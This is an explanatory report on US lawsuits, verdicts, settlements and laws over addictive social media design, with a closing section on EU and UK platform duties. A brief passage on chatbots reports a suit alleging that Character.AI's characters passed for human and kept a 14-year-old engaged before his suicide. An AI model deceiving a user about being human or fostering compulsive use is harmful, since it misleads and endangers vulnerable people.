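Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees similar lawsuits in California's state courts. In October 2023 she rejected both defences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Addiction Suits Go On in California State Court* (2023). Techdirt, a technology blog highly critical of the ruling, quotes a passage in which she held that social media platforms are not "products" under product liability law, but that the plaintiffs could sue for negligence. Negligence law covers services as well as goods, so the plaintiffs could challenge the design without proving that a feed is a product. The Star's *Kids suing social media over addiction find a win amid losses* (2023) reports that Kuhl pointed to the inequality between "unsophisticated minors" and companies with "total control over how their platforms functioned".

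Kuhl has tried to keep content and design apart ever since. In September 2025 she refused the companies' request to exclude most of the plaintiffs' expert witnesses, but wrote that a company cannot be negligent for deciding to let certain content appear, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025). Many of the experts had made what Kuhl called the "unsurprising observation" that some posts can harm minors, Mekelburg reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*. Their evidence had to concern the design or operation of the platforms.

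In a *Minute Order* from November 2025, Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court considered Meta's attempt to end the case of a young woman known as K.G.M. before trial. She noted that Meta was mostly repeating Section 230 arguments she had already decided. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that she sent three cases to bellwether trials. K.G.M. won hers in March 2026. *TikTok After Moody*, a note by Zhao in Harvard's law and technology journal, reports that Kuhl refused Meta and Google a new trial in June because the verdict was based on design features, not content.

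*Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes how K.G.M.'s lawyers built their case on features such as endless scrolling. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled that Section 230 barred product claims about that feature because she read the statute as protecting the act of publishing, including how much a company publishes and when. Kuhl read it as protecting companies only from liability for the posts themselves, so in her view it does not cover a feature that harms users regardless of what the posts contain.

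If autoplay keeps a teenager awake until 3 am with harmless cooking videos, the teenager can sue over the lost sleep under Kuhl's approach. Under Gonzalez Rogers's approach the claim fails, because without autoplay the company would be showing fewer videos. If another teenager's feed fills with diet videos and they develop an eating disorder, their claim is difficult before either judge because the harm depends on what the videos show. This is true even if their evidence of causation is better than the first teenager's.

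### Two appeals courts on recommendation algorithms

*M.P. v. Meta* arose from the murder of nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. A daughter of the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, one of the victims, argued that Facebook's algorithm was a defective product that had radicalised the killer, Dylann Roof, by feeding him racist posts to keep him engaged. The Fourth Circuit appeals court rejected the claim in February 2025. Judge Keenan wrote for the majority that arranging and sorting posts is an essential part of publishing, just as newspaper editors are still acting as publishers when they put the stories most likely to sell the paper at the top of the front page.

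The daughter also lost on causation because she had not said how much time Roof spent on Facebook or how his use of it led to the murders. Judge Rushing, who dissented in part, agreed that Section 230 protected the ordering of the feed but thought Facebook's suggestions to join extremist groups were its own speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025).

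*M.P.* does not settle the addiction cases. Keenan stressed that the daughter could not show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of content over another. Someone who lost sleep to an endless feed could try to show that the feed was dangerous regardless of which content it favoured. But the newspaper comparison helps the companies, because it implies that pursuing engagement is a normal aim of publishers.

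Six months earlier the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, had reached the opposite result in a case against TikTok. The company's algorithm had recommended a video of a choking dare to Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who had not searched for it. She copied the dare and died. In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc*, Judge Shwartz (2024) held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. Section 230 covers only information from someone else, so it did not block the lawsuit by Nylah's mother.

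Shwartz relied on the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), decided eight weeks earlier, which concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how platforms moderate and arrange posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed the challenges to the laws as a whole, as SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* explains. But the majority also wrote that a platform engages in its own expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its editorial judgement. Shwartz reasoned that if a curated feed is the company's speech under the First Amendment, it is also the company's speech under Section 230.

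It is questionable whether choosing what to show makes users' material the company's own. A newspaper's letters page expresses the editor's judgement, but the letters still come from readers. Section 230 forbids treating a service as a publisher, and publishers choose and arrange what others write. If choosing makes the material the company's own, the statute protects little beyond passive storage, and companies again have a reason not to moderate. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* calls this risk a new "moderator's dilemma". Eric Goldman's *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024) also criticises the *Anderson* ruling.

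The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, defends the court's result but not its reasoning. EPIC's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* argues that the mother was suing TikTok for its own conduct in pushing such videos at vulnerable children, rather than for hosting them. Judge Matey, who agreed with part of the outcome, reasoned instead that Section 230 protected TikTok for hosting the videos but not for recommending them when it knew they could do harm.

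Shwartz limited the ruling to recommendations made without a specific request from the user. If Nylah had found the video through a search, the result might have been different. Shwartz also acknowledged that the ruling might conflict with earlier decisions in other circuits. Goldman notes in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* that TikTok could have asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict but abandoned its appeal. The law on recommendations therefore depends on where a plaintiff sues.

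### What *Moody* left open

The Supreme Court examined only Facebook's main feed and YouTube's homepage, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. Both companies rank posts partly by their own rules about what is acceptable. In a footnote, the majority declined to decide whether the First Amendment also protects algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

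State attorneys general have used that gap against TikTok. Fourteen of them sued in October 2024, and Zhao counts at least ten who have since defeated TikTok's motions to dismiss. Some judges relied on the footnote, including one in North Carolina who thought a reasonable person would see the feed as reflecting the user's choices, not TikTok's. Others held that features such as endless scrolling do harm regardless of what the videos contain. A South Carolina judge added that the First Amendment does not protect knowing misrepresentations in commerce, which gives states another argument if a company has misled people about safety.

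Zhao proposes that, to decide whether a feed is speech, courts ask what information goes into its algorithm and what the company has set it to maximise. Zhao argues that an algorithm cannot convey the company's opinion of a video if it uses only records of behaviour, such as viewing time and likes, and maximises only engagement. Balkin, the law professor who developed the idea of information fiduciaries, disagrees, because people chose to maximise engagement and programmed the algorithm to do so. Zhao answers that if relevance to the user counts as a message, even a chronological feed would qualify as protected speech.

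It is harder to say whether any real feed fits the description. Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, two scholars whom Zhao cites, think almost none does. X's formula comes close, but X also filters out spam and gore, and most large platforms weigh quality as well as engagement. Zhao would treat moderation and ranking as separate systems, which is easier when a company removes bad posts than when it lowers their scores. The judges in the TikTok cases have so far had to assume that the states' descriptions of the algorithm are accurate, but evidence at trial may show otherwise.

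Each side also has to be careful how it describes the feed, because a description that helps it on one defence can hurt it on the other.

| How a court sees the feed | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own expression | No protection, under *Anderson* | Probably protected |
| Automatic sorting of other people's posts | Protected, under *M.P.* | Left open by *Moody* |
| A design that does harm whatever the posts contain | Gonzalez Rogers and Kuhl disagree | Several state judges have allowed claims |

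TikTok accepted in *Anderson* that its algorithm, as the mother described it, was like the ones in *Moody*. That concession would help TikTok claim First Amendment protection, but Judge Shwartz relied on it to deny TikTok immunity under Section 230. Illinois alleges that TikTok's algorithm recommends videos without regard to what they show. This weakens TikTok's First Amendment defence, but makes it harder for Illinois to avoid Section 230 by calling a recommendation TikTok's own speech.

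### Meta's early appeal

Meta tried to get an appeals court to rule on Section 230 before the federal trials. A party normally cannot appeal until the final judgment. A narrow exception covers rulings that conclusively settle an important question, separate from the merits, that an appeals court could not effectively review later. Meta argued that Section 230 gives companies a right not to be tried, which they would lose for good once a trial began.

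On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit disagreed and held that it had no jurisdiction. Section 230 is a defence to liability, so an appeals court can still give a company the law's full benefit after a trial by overturning the judgment. Meta had pointed to a clause under which "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws. The judges read this as a rule about which law prevails. They noted that Congress is explicit when it wants to spare someone a trial, as it was in a statute on public health emergencies. Gonzalez Rogers had also said she might reconsider her rulings, so they were not conclusive.

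The decision let about 2,400 lawsuits continue, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026). It did not address whether Gonzalez Rogers was right about any particular feature. Meta settled with the states 16 days later, so their case is unlikely to resolve that question. Meta and Google have said they will appeal the Los Angeles verdict, and that appeal may resolve it.

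### Laws that regulate feeds directly

A legislature can require a different design without proving that the old one injured any particular person, but the law must satisfy the First Amendment. If the law depends on what speech is about, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Otherwise they apply an easier test, under which the state must show that the law serves an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

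California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers most feeds that select posts using information about the user, so companies can still offer a non-personalised feed. Until 2027, the rule protects only users a company knows are minors. From then on, companies must use age assurance. The law also restricts notifications at night and during school hours, and requires companies to hide like counts by default.

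NetChoice, a trade association that represents Meta and Google, challenged the law. In December 2024 a federal judge blocked the limits on notifications but not the rule on feeds. In a passage that Zhao quotes, the judge saw "no apparent message being conveyed" by feeds based solely on a user's past activity. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit also declined to block the feed rule, but it blocked the default on like counts because that rule singled out a particular kind of content. The court held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works, so a trade association could not argue the point for all its members. Individual companies can still bring challenges.

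New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, has a similar rule on feeds for under-18s and bars notifications about those feeds between midnight and 6 am unless a parent agrees. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Attorney General Letitia James proposed rules in September 2025.

Virginia limited time instead of ranking. Its 2025 law, set to take effect in January 2026, requires platforms to limit users under 16 to one hour a day on each app unless a parent changes the limit. NetChoice sued over this law too. A time limit is harder to defend as a rule about design because it blocks everything on the app, including news and messages from friends, while a rule on ranking leaves every post available.

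Minnesota and California have passed laws requiring mental health warnings. From 2027, California's law will require apps to show minors a warning for ten seconds when they first open the app each day, and for at least 30 seconds after three hours of use. These laws compel speech rather than restrict it. The Supreme Court has been more willing to accept required disclosures when they are factual and uncontroversial, so the scientific dispute matters in court. A label stating that social media causes depression would be hard to call uncontroversial, given the National Academies' 2023 report.

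Congress has considered a broader duty in the Kids Online Safety Act. The version the Senate passed 91 to 3 in July 2024 would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features to reduce harms to minors, including compulsive use and eating disorders. The House did not vote on it. After the verdicts of March 2026, one of its sponsors, Senator Marsha Blackburn, was still urging colleagues to take it up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Opponents fear that a company worried about eating disorders would remove lawful posts about food and bodies. That objection is weaker against a duty that covers only compulsive use.

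A settlement can go further than a statute because a company may agree to terms the government could not impose. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, reports criticism that some changes Meta accepted in August would fail a First Amendment challenge if a law required them.

### Chatbots

Plaintiffs are now making similar claims about chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of an app that lets users talk to artificial characters after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She blamed the app's design, including how its characters passed for human. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case continue. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that the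 characters' output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider either point. Several states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, later that year.

Section 230 will probably protect chatbot companies less than social media platforms, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, not another user. The First Amendment therefore matters more. A chatbot company can argue that its replies express ideas, as a book does, while a plaintiff can answer that the harm came from features such as a simulated personality that encourages a lonely teenager to keep talking.

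## The 2026 trials and Meta's settlement with the US states

Lawsuits over the design of social media reached juries in 2026. In March a Santa Fe jury ruled against Meta in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, and a day later a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for one young woman's depression and anxiety. In August a judge in Santa Fe made further findings in the New Mexico case. Later that month Meta settled with most of the other states, eight days into a trial in Oakland.

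### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

Kaley, whom court papers call K.G.M., comes from Chico, California, and was 20 when her case reached trial. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, two years below Meta's minimum age. According to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026), her lawyer said she had her first Instagram account at 9 and that her use peaked at 16 hours a day. She sued four companies in 2023. Snap and TikTok settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, leaving Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, as defendants.

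Kaley testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received. She withdrew from her friends and family and found it hard to concentrate in class. She said she compared herself with others constantly, used beauty filters, and developed depression and body dysmorphia. To get past Section 230, her lawyers blamed endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and filters instead of the posts she saw.

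Mark Zuckerberg told the jury that if people were not having a good experience, "why would they keep using the product?" This is the argument from revealed preference again, but research shows that people can keep using a product because they struggle with self-control or because they would be worse off leaving while others stay. The argument is weaker still for a child who joined before she was old enough to have an account.

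The companies offered other explanations for her illness. They cited medical records that indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, which could have made her ill on its own. They also said she had turned to the platforms to cope with existing problems, which would make her heavy use a symptom of those problems. They stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

The jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her troubles, not which of these causes came first or mattered most. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Suppose abuse at home would have taken a girl to 4 on an invented ten-point scale of depression, and compulsive use of an app took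 her from 4 to 7. The abuse did more of the damage, but the app was still a substantial factor. If she would have reached 7 without using the app, the companies have a good defence.

Statistics about teenagers cannot show which of these happened to Kaley, so her lawyers needed evidence about her, such as how young she was when she started using the apps, how she used them and what she did with the filters. The jurors heard five weeks of testimony from therapists, engineers, executives and Kaley herself. They learned more about her than a survey could record, but no one could observe how she would have fared without Instagram.

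The jury of seven women and five men found both companies negligent. Judge Kuhl had ruled that the platforms are not products and had let the case proceed as a negligence claim, so Michigan Public's description of the verdict as the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products is imprecise.

The award was $6 million, half to compensate Kaley and half to punish the companies. Meta has to pay 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google the other $1.8 million. This split divides the award between the companies and is not a finding that Instagram caused 70% of her illness. One juror told reporters, "We wanted them to feel it." Meta's share equals about nine minutes of its revenue at the rate it earned in the second quarter of 2026.

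The verdict matters more for related lawsuits than for the award itself. Michigan Public counted about 2,000 of them, brought by parents and school districts. If all of them ended in the same award, the companies would owe $12 billion. The total is only an illustration, since plaintiffs' histories differ and some would lose.

In June, Kuhl refused the companies a new trial, and both have said they will appeal. Google argues that YouTube is a streaming service, not social media. Appeals courts mainly correct errors of law and seldom reweigh the evidence, so an appeal is more likely to settle what Section 230 covers than whether Instagram made Kaley ill. A second Los Angeles trial ended in settlements in October and November, so it produced no verdict to compare with Kaley's.

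### What the New Mexico jury counted

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. Judge Bryan Biedscheid divided the case in two. A jury heard the claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, in February and March 2026. The judge heard the public nuisance claim himself in May.

Reports differ on what the jury's verdict covered. Michigan Public describes it as a penalty for failing to protect young users from predators, while ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) says the jurors determined that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health. The jurors had to answer a narrower question, which Biedscheid quotes in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). To count the violations, they had to estimate how many people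 under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because they were not properly informed of the alleged risks, or would not have used it if they had been.

The jurors settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had an average of about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024. The verdict means that Meta misled the public about risks that would have mattered to tens of thousands of teenagers, but not that any of them became ill. Biedscheid had kept most of the evidence about statewide harm out of this part of the case to avoid confusing the jury.

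### The judge's finding on cause

In August Biedscheid went further and found that New Mexico has a youth mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms are a significant contributing cause of it. Unlike jurors, a judge has to give written reasons, so outsiders can check the evidence behind this finding.

The legal test was again undemanding. Under New Mexico's instruction on causation, something causes harm if it contributes to the harm and is reasonably connected to it as a significant link. It need not be the only explanation. Meta pointed out that teenagers in the state also face poverty, violence and abuse. Biedscheid replied with the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, under which someone who injures an unusually fragile person is responsible for the whole injury. When Meta also pointed to its rivals, he relied on a California case in which lead paint makers were liable for a public nuisance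 even though other companies had contributed to it.

The most precise evidence came from Zachary Ward, a health science expert who testified for the state. Ward estimated what share of each problem would not exist without social media. He reviewed the medical literature and used New Mexico's 2023 survey of pupils, adjusting for the other influences it recorded.

| Problem among young people in New Mexico | Share that Ward attributed to social media |
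|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Disordered eating (middle school pupils only) | 40% |

Ward estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media.

Epidemiologists usually calculate such a share from two numbers, the proportion of people exposed (p) and the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among the rest (r):

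share = p(r − 1) / [1 + p(r − 1)]

Among New Mexico's high school students, those who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. To illustrate the formula, suppose 70% of students were in the heavier group. If social media caused the whole difference, r is 1.36 and the share is 0.252 / 1.252, or about 20%. If it caused half of the difference and family troubles or other influences caused the rest, r falls to 1.18 and the share to about 11%. If the difference arose only because depression led students to use social media more, the share is zero.

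The result therefore depends on how much of the difference is causal, which a survey taken at one moment is poorly suited to showing. Ward could adjust only for what the survey had asked about. His estimate for depression is also high compared with the best natural experiment. Braghieri and colleagues calculated, on strong assumptions, that Facebook could explain 24% of the *rise* in severe depression among college students, whereas Ward attributed 26% of *all* depressive symptoms to social media, including those that would have existed at the lower rates of twenty years ago.

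Twenge also testified for the state, saying that most long-term studies confirm that adolescents' social media use leads to depression. The published studies are more divided, and some of the largest found no effect. Three of Meta's experts testified that the research does not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider the evidence as a whole. He also remarked that none of the three regularly treats patients. But clinical experience is a doubtful guide here, because psychiatrists see the children who became ill and not the much larger number who use the same apps without trouble.

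Another gap between the evidence and the finding is that Ward's figures cover social media in general, while the defendant was Meta. Biedscheid cited a 2024 survey in which 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, against 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. To connect the crisis to Meta, he relied largely on people who work in education. An official at the state's education department testified that when superintendents complain about social media, they usually mean Instagram. An assistant principal said Instagram made bullying and fighting worse. Such accounts are useful evidence about what disrupts a school day, but they cannot separate Instagram's effect on depression from TikTok's.

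Biedscheid found that Meta's recommendations had connected children with adults who wanted to exploit them, and this part of the ruling does not depend on the science of depression. In an internal test from 2019, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. A reader who doubts Ward's percentages can still accept that this was a nuisance and that changing the recommendations would reduce it.

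### The polluting factory and the $567 million fund

During the trial, Meta compared itself to a factory that pollutes the air. Its lawyers argued that a court may order the owner to stop the emissions and repair the existing harm, but may not demolish the factory or make the owner treat unrelated illnesses far into the future. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta. He wrote that the platforms are the factory, the posts and advertisements are its output, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children are the pollution. Because these harms spread beyond the premises like smoke, to schools, hospitals and the police, they were a public nuisance and not just a collection of private injuries.

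The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's $375 million. According to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026), $420 million of the fund goes to treatment and $90 million to screening. The rest goes to prevention, referrals and oversight, and none of the fund compensates individual teenagers.

The state had asked for much more. Biedscheid cut its fifteen-year plan to five years because a longer one would pay for harms that do not yet exist. He refused to make Meta pay to build new clinics, and reduced the total again because other companies share the blame. These cuts partly address the objection that the causal finding did not separate Meta from its rivals.

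### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

Biedscheid agreed with the state that autoplay, endless scrolling, like counts and algorithmic recommendations together encourage addictive or problematic use. The US Surgeon General had recommended earlier in 2026 that companies remove several of these features. But Biedscheid did not order Meta to change autoplay, endless scrolling or the design of its ranking algorithms.

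A court that altered these features might violate the First Amendment and Section 230, because the features determine how users see other people's posts. Biedscheid had held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability for its design, but he thought it did limit the remedy. He also thought it would be unfair to restrict the features only at Meta, the one company in court, when all the large platforms use them. Doing so could damage Meta's business and send teenagers to its competitors, so he thought legislatures and regulators should set the restrictions. He found the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational", with nothing a court could measure, and compared them to putting the factory in receivership to stop its pollution.

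He did act on features he considered less connected with content. The order bars most notifications to under-18s between 10 pm and 7 am and during school hours, and requires Meta to hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them. Meta also may not recommend a minor's account to adults who aren't connected to the minor. This limits what the algorithm can recommend but doesn't change the ranking formula.

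The order also limits minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, an average of three hours a day. Few teenagers would reach that limit. Meta's data showed that the 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users who spent the most time on the site used it for at least 290 minutes a day, or about 145 hours a month. Because the limit is monthly, a teenager could also stay up all night using the apps several times before reaching it.

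Some of these measures may be hard to defend on appeal. The Ninth Circuit blocked California's rule on like counts because the rule singled out a kind of content. Biedscheid thought like counts had little to do with content, and the Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind New Mexico courts. He also imposed a compulsory time limit, although Judge Gonzalez Rogers had held that Section 230 bars claims over a failure to set default time limits.

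He relied on disclosure for the features he could not change. Meta must show new users under 18 a daily screen for their first thirty days, explaining topics such as how a feed can draw people into a "rabbit hole" and how to reset it. It must also show all minors a banner with links to safety information at least once a week. These screens may do little for compulsive users, given how little TikTok's prompt reduced teenagers' use. They fit better with the jury's verdict, which was about what Meta had failed to tell people.

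Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that it was disappointing that the measures left autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendations unchanged, though she welcomed the rule on like counts. Brooke Istook of the Heat Initiative, a campaign group, was glad that a court would check Meta's work. But Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor and will rely mainly on reports that Meta must file every six months. Meta said that the claims misrepresent the facts and that it will appeal. The measures cover only users in New Mexico.

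### The consent judgment

The federal trial in Oakland began on 18 August 2026 with claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. These four states accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks to adolescents, according to the Daily Journal, and others accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. A verdict for the states would therefore have mainly concerned deception and privacy, as in Santa Fe.

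The jury never reached a verdict. On 26 August the parties asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a consent judgment, and she signed it the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta then had six months, until late February 2027, to change its products.

The terms overlap with the New Mexico order but go further in several places. The table's information on the consent judgment comes from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

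| Rule for users under 18 | New Mexico order | Consent judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | 90 hours a month | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Use at night | No block | Blocked from midnight to 6 am, unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Mostly off from 10 pm to 7 am and in school hours | Off by default at the same times |
| Like counts | Hidden, unless a parent agrees to show them | Hidden, unless a supervising parent chooses otherwise |
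| Cosmetic-surgery filters | No rule | Banned |
| Ranking of the feed | No change | A non-personalised feed as an option |
| Oversight | Reports to the court every six months | An independent auditor |

According to Calvert, the banned filters are those that reshape or idealise a face in a way that only cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up could achieve. Meta once banned such filters itself, then lifted the ban. The judgment also requires Meta to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and forbids it from making misleading statements about its safety features.

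The rules depend on knowing who is under 18. Meta must introduce age assurance to find teenagers who claim to be adults, and must identify and remove children under 13. Biedscheid had found this the hardest part of his own order. A federal privacy law restricts collecting data from children under 13, even to find out their age, and few children that young have identity documents. The settlement pairs Meta's age checks with a legal release, and ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture* warns that other companies building similar systems cannot assume the release covers them.

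The default limits are the most promising terms. Limits that were hard to override reduced adults' use in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, whereas TikTok's dismissible prompt barely changed teenagers' use. Under the consent judgment, teenagers cannot dismiss the limit, but a parent can. It is less certain that reducing use will improve anyone's mental health, because the wellbeing of the adults in the experiment did not improve significantly and teenagers who reach the limit may continue on TikTok.

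The non-personalised feed will probably have the least effect, because teenagers have to choose it and few users ever use the controls over how their feeds are ranked. It is the only term that deals directly with ranking by engagement.

### How much Meta will pay

News reports put the total at either $17 billion or $18 billion. The California attorney general announced "up to $17 billion" over ten years, and PPC Land gives the maximum in the agreement's exhibits as $17.2 billion. The $18 billion figure includes a separate deal with Texas, which announced on the same day that Meta would pay it more than $1 billion on similar terms. This is presumably why JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) refers to $18 billion in "settlements", in the plural.

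The reported number of states varies for the same reason. The consent judgment covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026), and Texas brings the total to 48 states. California's list of participants also leaves out Florida, which had helped lead the original investigation, and New Mexico, which had won its own case.

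Neither total is guaranteed. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that, according to Meta, 30% of the money, about $5.3 billion, depends on its rivals. The states will receive it only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit, and together pay the same amount. (Thirty per cent of $17.2 billion is nearer $5.2 billion, so one of these figures is rounded or based on a slightly different total.) Meta must pay the remaining $12 billion or so whatever its rivals do. California's share ranges from $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, a difference that is also close to 30% of the higher figure.

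Even the maximum of $17.2 billion is modest for a company of Meta's size. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to about $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.7% of Meta's revenue at its rate in the second quarter of 2026. The restrictions on teenagers' use may matter more to the company than the money.

The condition about rivals is meant to solve the competition problem that troubled Biedscheid. If YouTube and TikTok join, Meta's own daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one and its night block lengthens to run from 10 pm to 7 am. Teenagers would then have fewer places to go when their time on Instagram ran out. Meta (2026) calls on both companies to join, arguing that the protections will be truly effective only if they do.

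But the rivals have little reason to accept, because they would have to pay billions of dollars and give up some of the time teenagers spend on their platforms. If they wait, they might gain the users Instagram turns away. Meta would owe more if it persuaded them to accept. The states have the clearest interest in seeing the condition met, which gives them another reason to press their cases against TikTok and bring new ones against Google.

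The planned trial with school pupils in Bradford will test something close to the settlement's stricter version, the one-hour rule that would apply if Meta's rivals joined. Because the trial's limit covers several platforms at once, its results will be more useful for judging that rule than for judging the two-hour limit on Meta's apps alone.

### What Meta conceded

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the settlement would make social media less dangerous for children. Meta presents it as an extension of its long-standing work to support teenagers and their parents, which it can do because it admitted no liability in the settlement. The judgment also sets no standard of care, so a plaintiff in another case cannot use the two-hour limit as the standard for what a reasonable company would have done.

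A company that expects to win may still pay a large sum to avoid the risk of a much larger loss, so the size of Meta's settlement is not evidence that Instagram causes depression. If Meta's lawyers saw a 30% chance of a $60 billion judgment, the expected loss would be 0.3 × $60 billion = $18 billion, and settling for that amount would make sense even if they believed every claim was false. By settling, Meta also avoided weeks of testimony from its own staff. EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's internal research, which may well have raised the company's estimate of the risk. Deception claims can succeed on such documents whether or not the harm described in them is as large as the states believe.

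### The cases of families and school districts

The settlement resolves only the states' claims, so the lawsuits by families and school districts continue. They make up most of the roughly 2,400 federal cases that the Ninth Circuit allowed to go ahead in August. At the time of the settlement, the next federal bellwether trial was due in February 2027, according to the Daily Journal.

Unlike Kaley, a school district has to show that the design of the platforms raised its own costs, not that an app made a particular pupil ill. If social media increased the share of pupils with depression from 5% to 6%, a district with 20,000 pupils would have 200 extra cases. It could need more counsellors even if nobody could say which pupils those were. Estimates like Ward's are therefore more useful to a district than to an individual, and the companies have more reason to attack them. The district would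 also have to show how much of the increase came from features it can legally sue over, and Ward's figures do not separate the effects of endless scrolling or notifications from those of the rest of social media.

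## European and British duties to assess and reduce design risks

European and British law requires large platforms to look for risks in their own designs and reduce them. Regulators can therefore act much earlier than a court hearing an injury claim, which starts with one person's illness and looks for its cause. A small rise in depression across a million users can give a regulator reason to demand a change, even if no individual case can be traced to the platform.

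### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, puts its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Three of its articles matter most for persuasive design:

- **Article 34** makes these platforms assess the risks of their services every year, and again before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider foreseeable harm as well as actual harm, including harm to minors and to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and how their recommendation systems contribute to it.
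- **Article 35** makes them reduce the risks they find by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which can include redesigning the interface or changing the algorithm.
- **Article 28** applies to smaller platforms too, apart from those run by very small companies. A platform that minors can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties of the largest platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Based on Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, annualized, its maximum fine would be about $14.6 billion, nearly as much as the maximum it could pay the American states over ten years.

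Article 38 also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. This version can include posts from accounts the user does not follow. TikTok's shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, so other people's engagement still helps decide what appears. Users also have to find the option and keep it switched on. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to respect Dutch users' choice of such a feed, because its apps kept returning them to the profiled one.

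### TikTok Lite and the finding on addictive design

The Commission has had its quickest success with TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, which they could exchange for gift vouchers. The Commission objected that TikTok had launched the scheme without first assessing the risk of addiction, which Article 34 requires, and threatened to suspend it. The Commission did not have to show that the points had made anyone ill. TikTok suspended the scheme within days, and in August 2024 it made a legally binding promise to withdraw it permanently from the EU.

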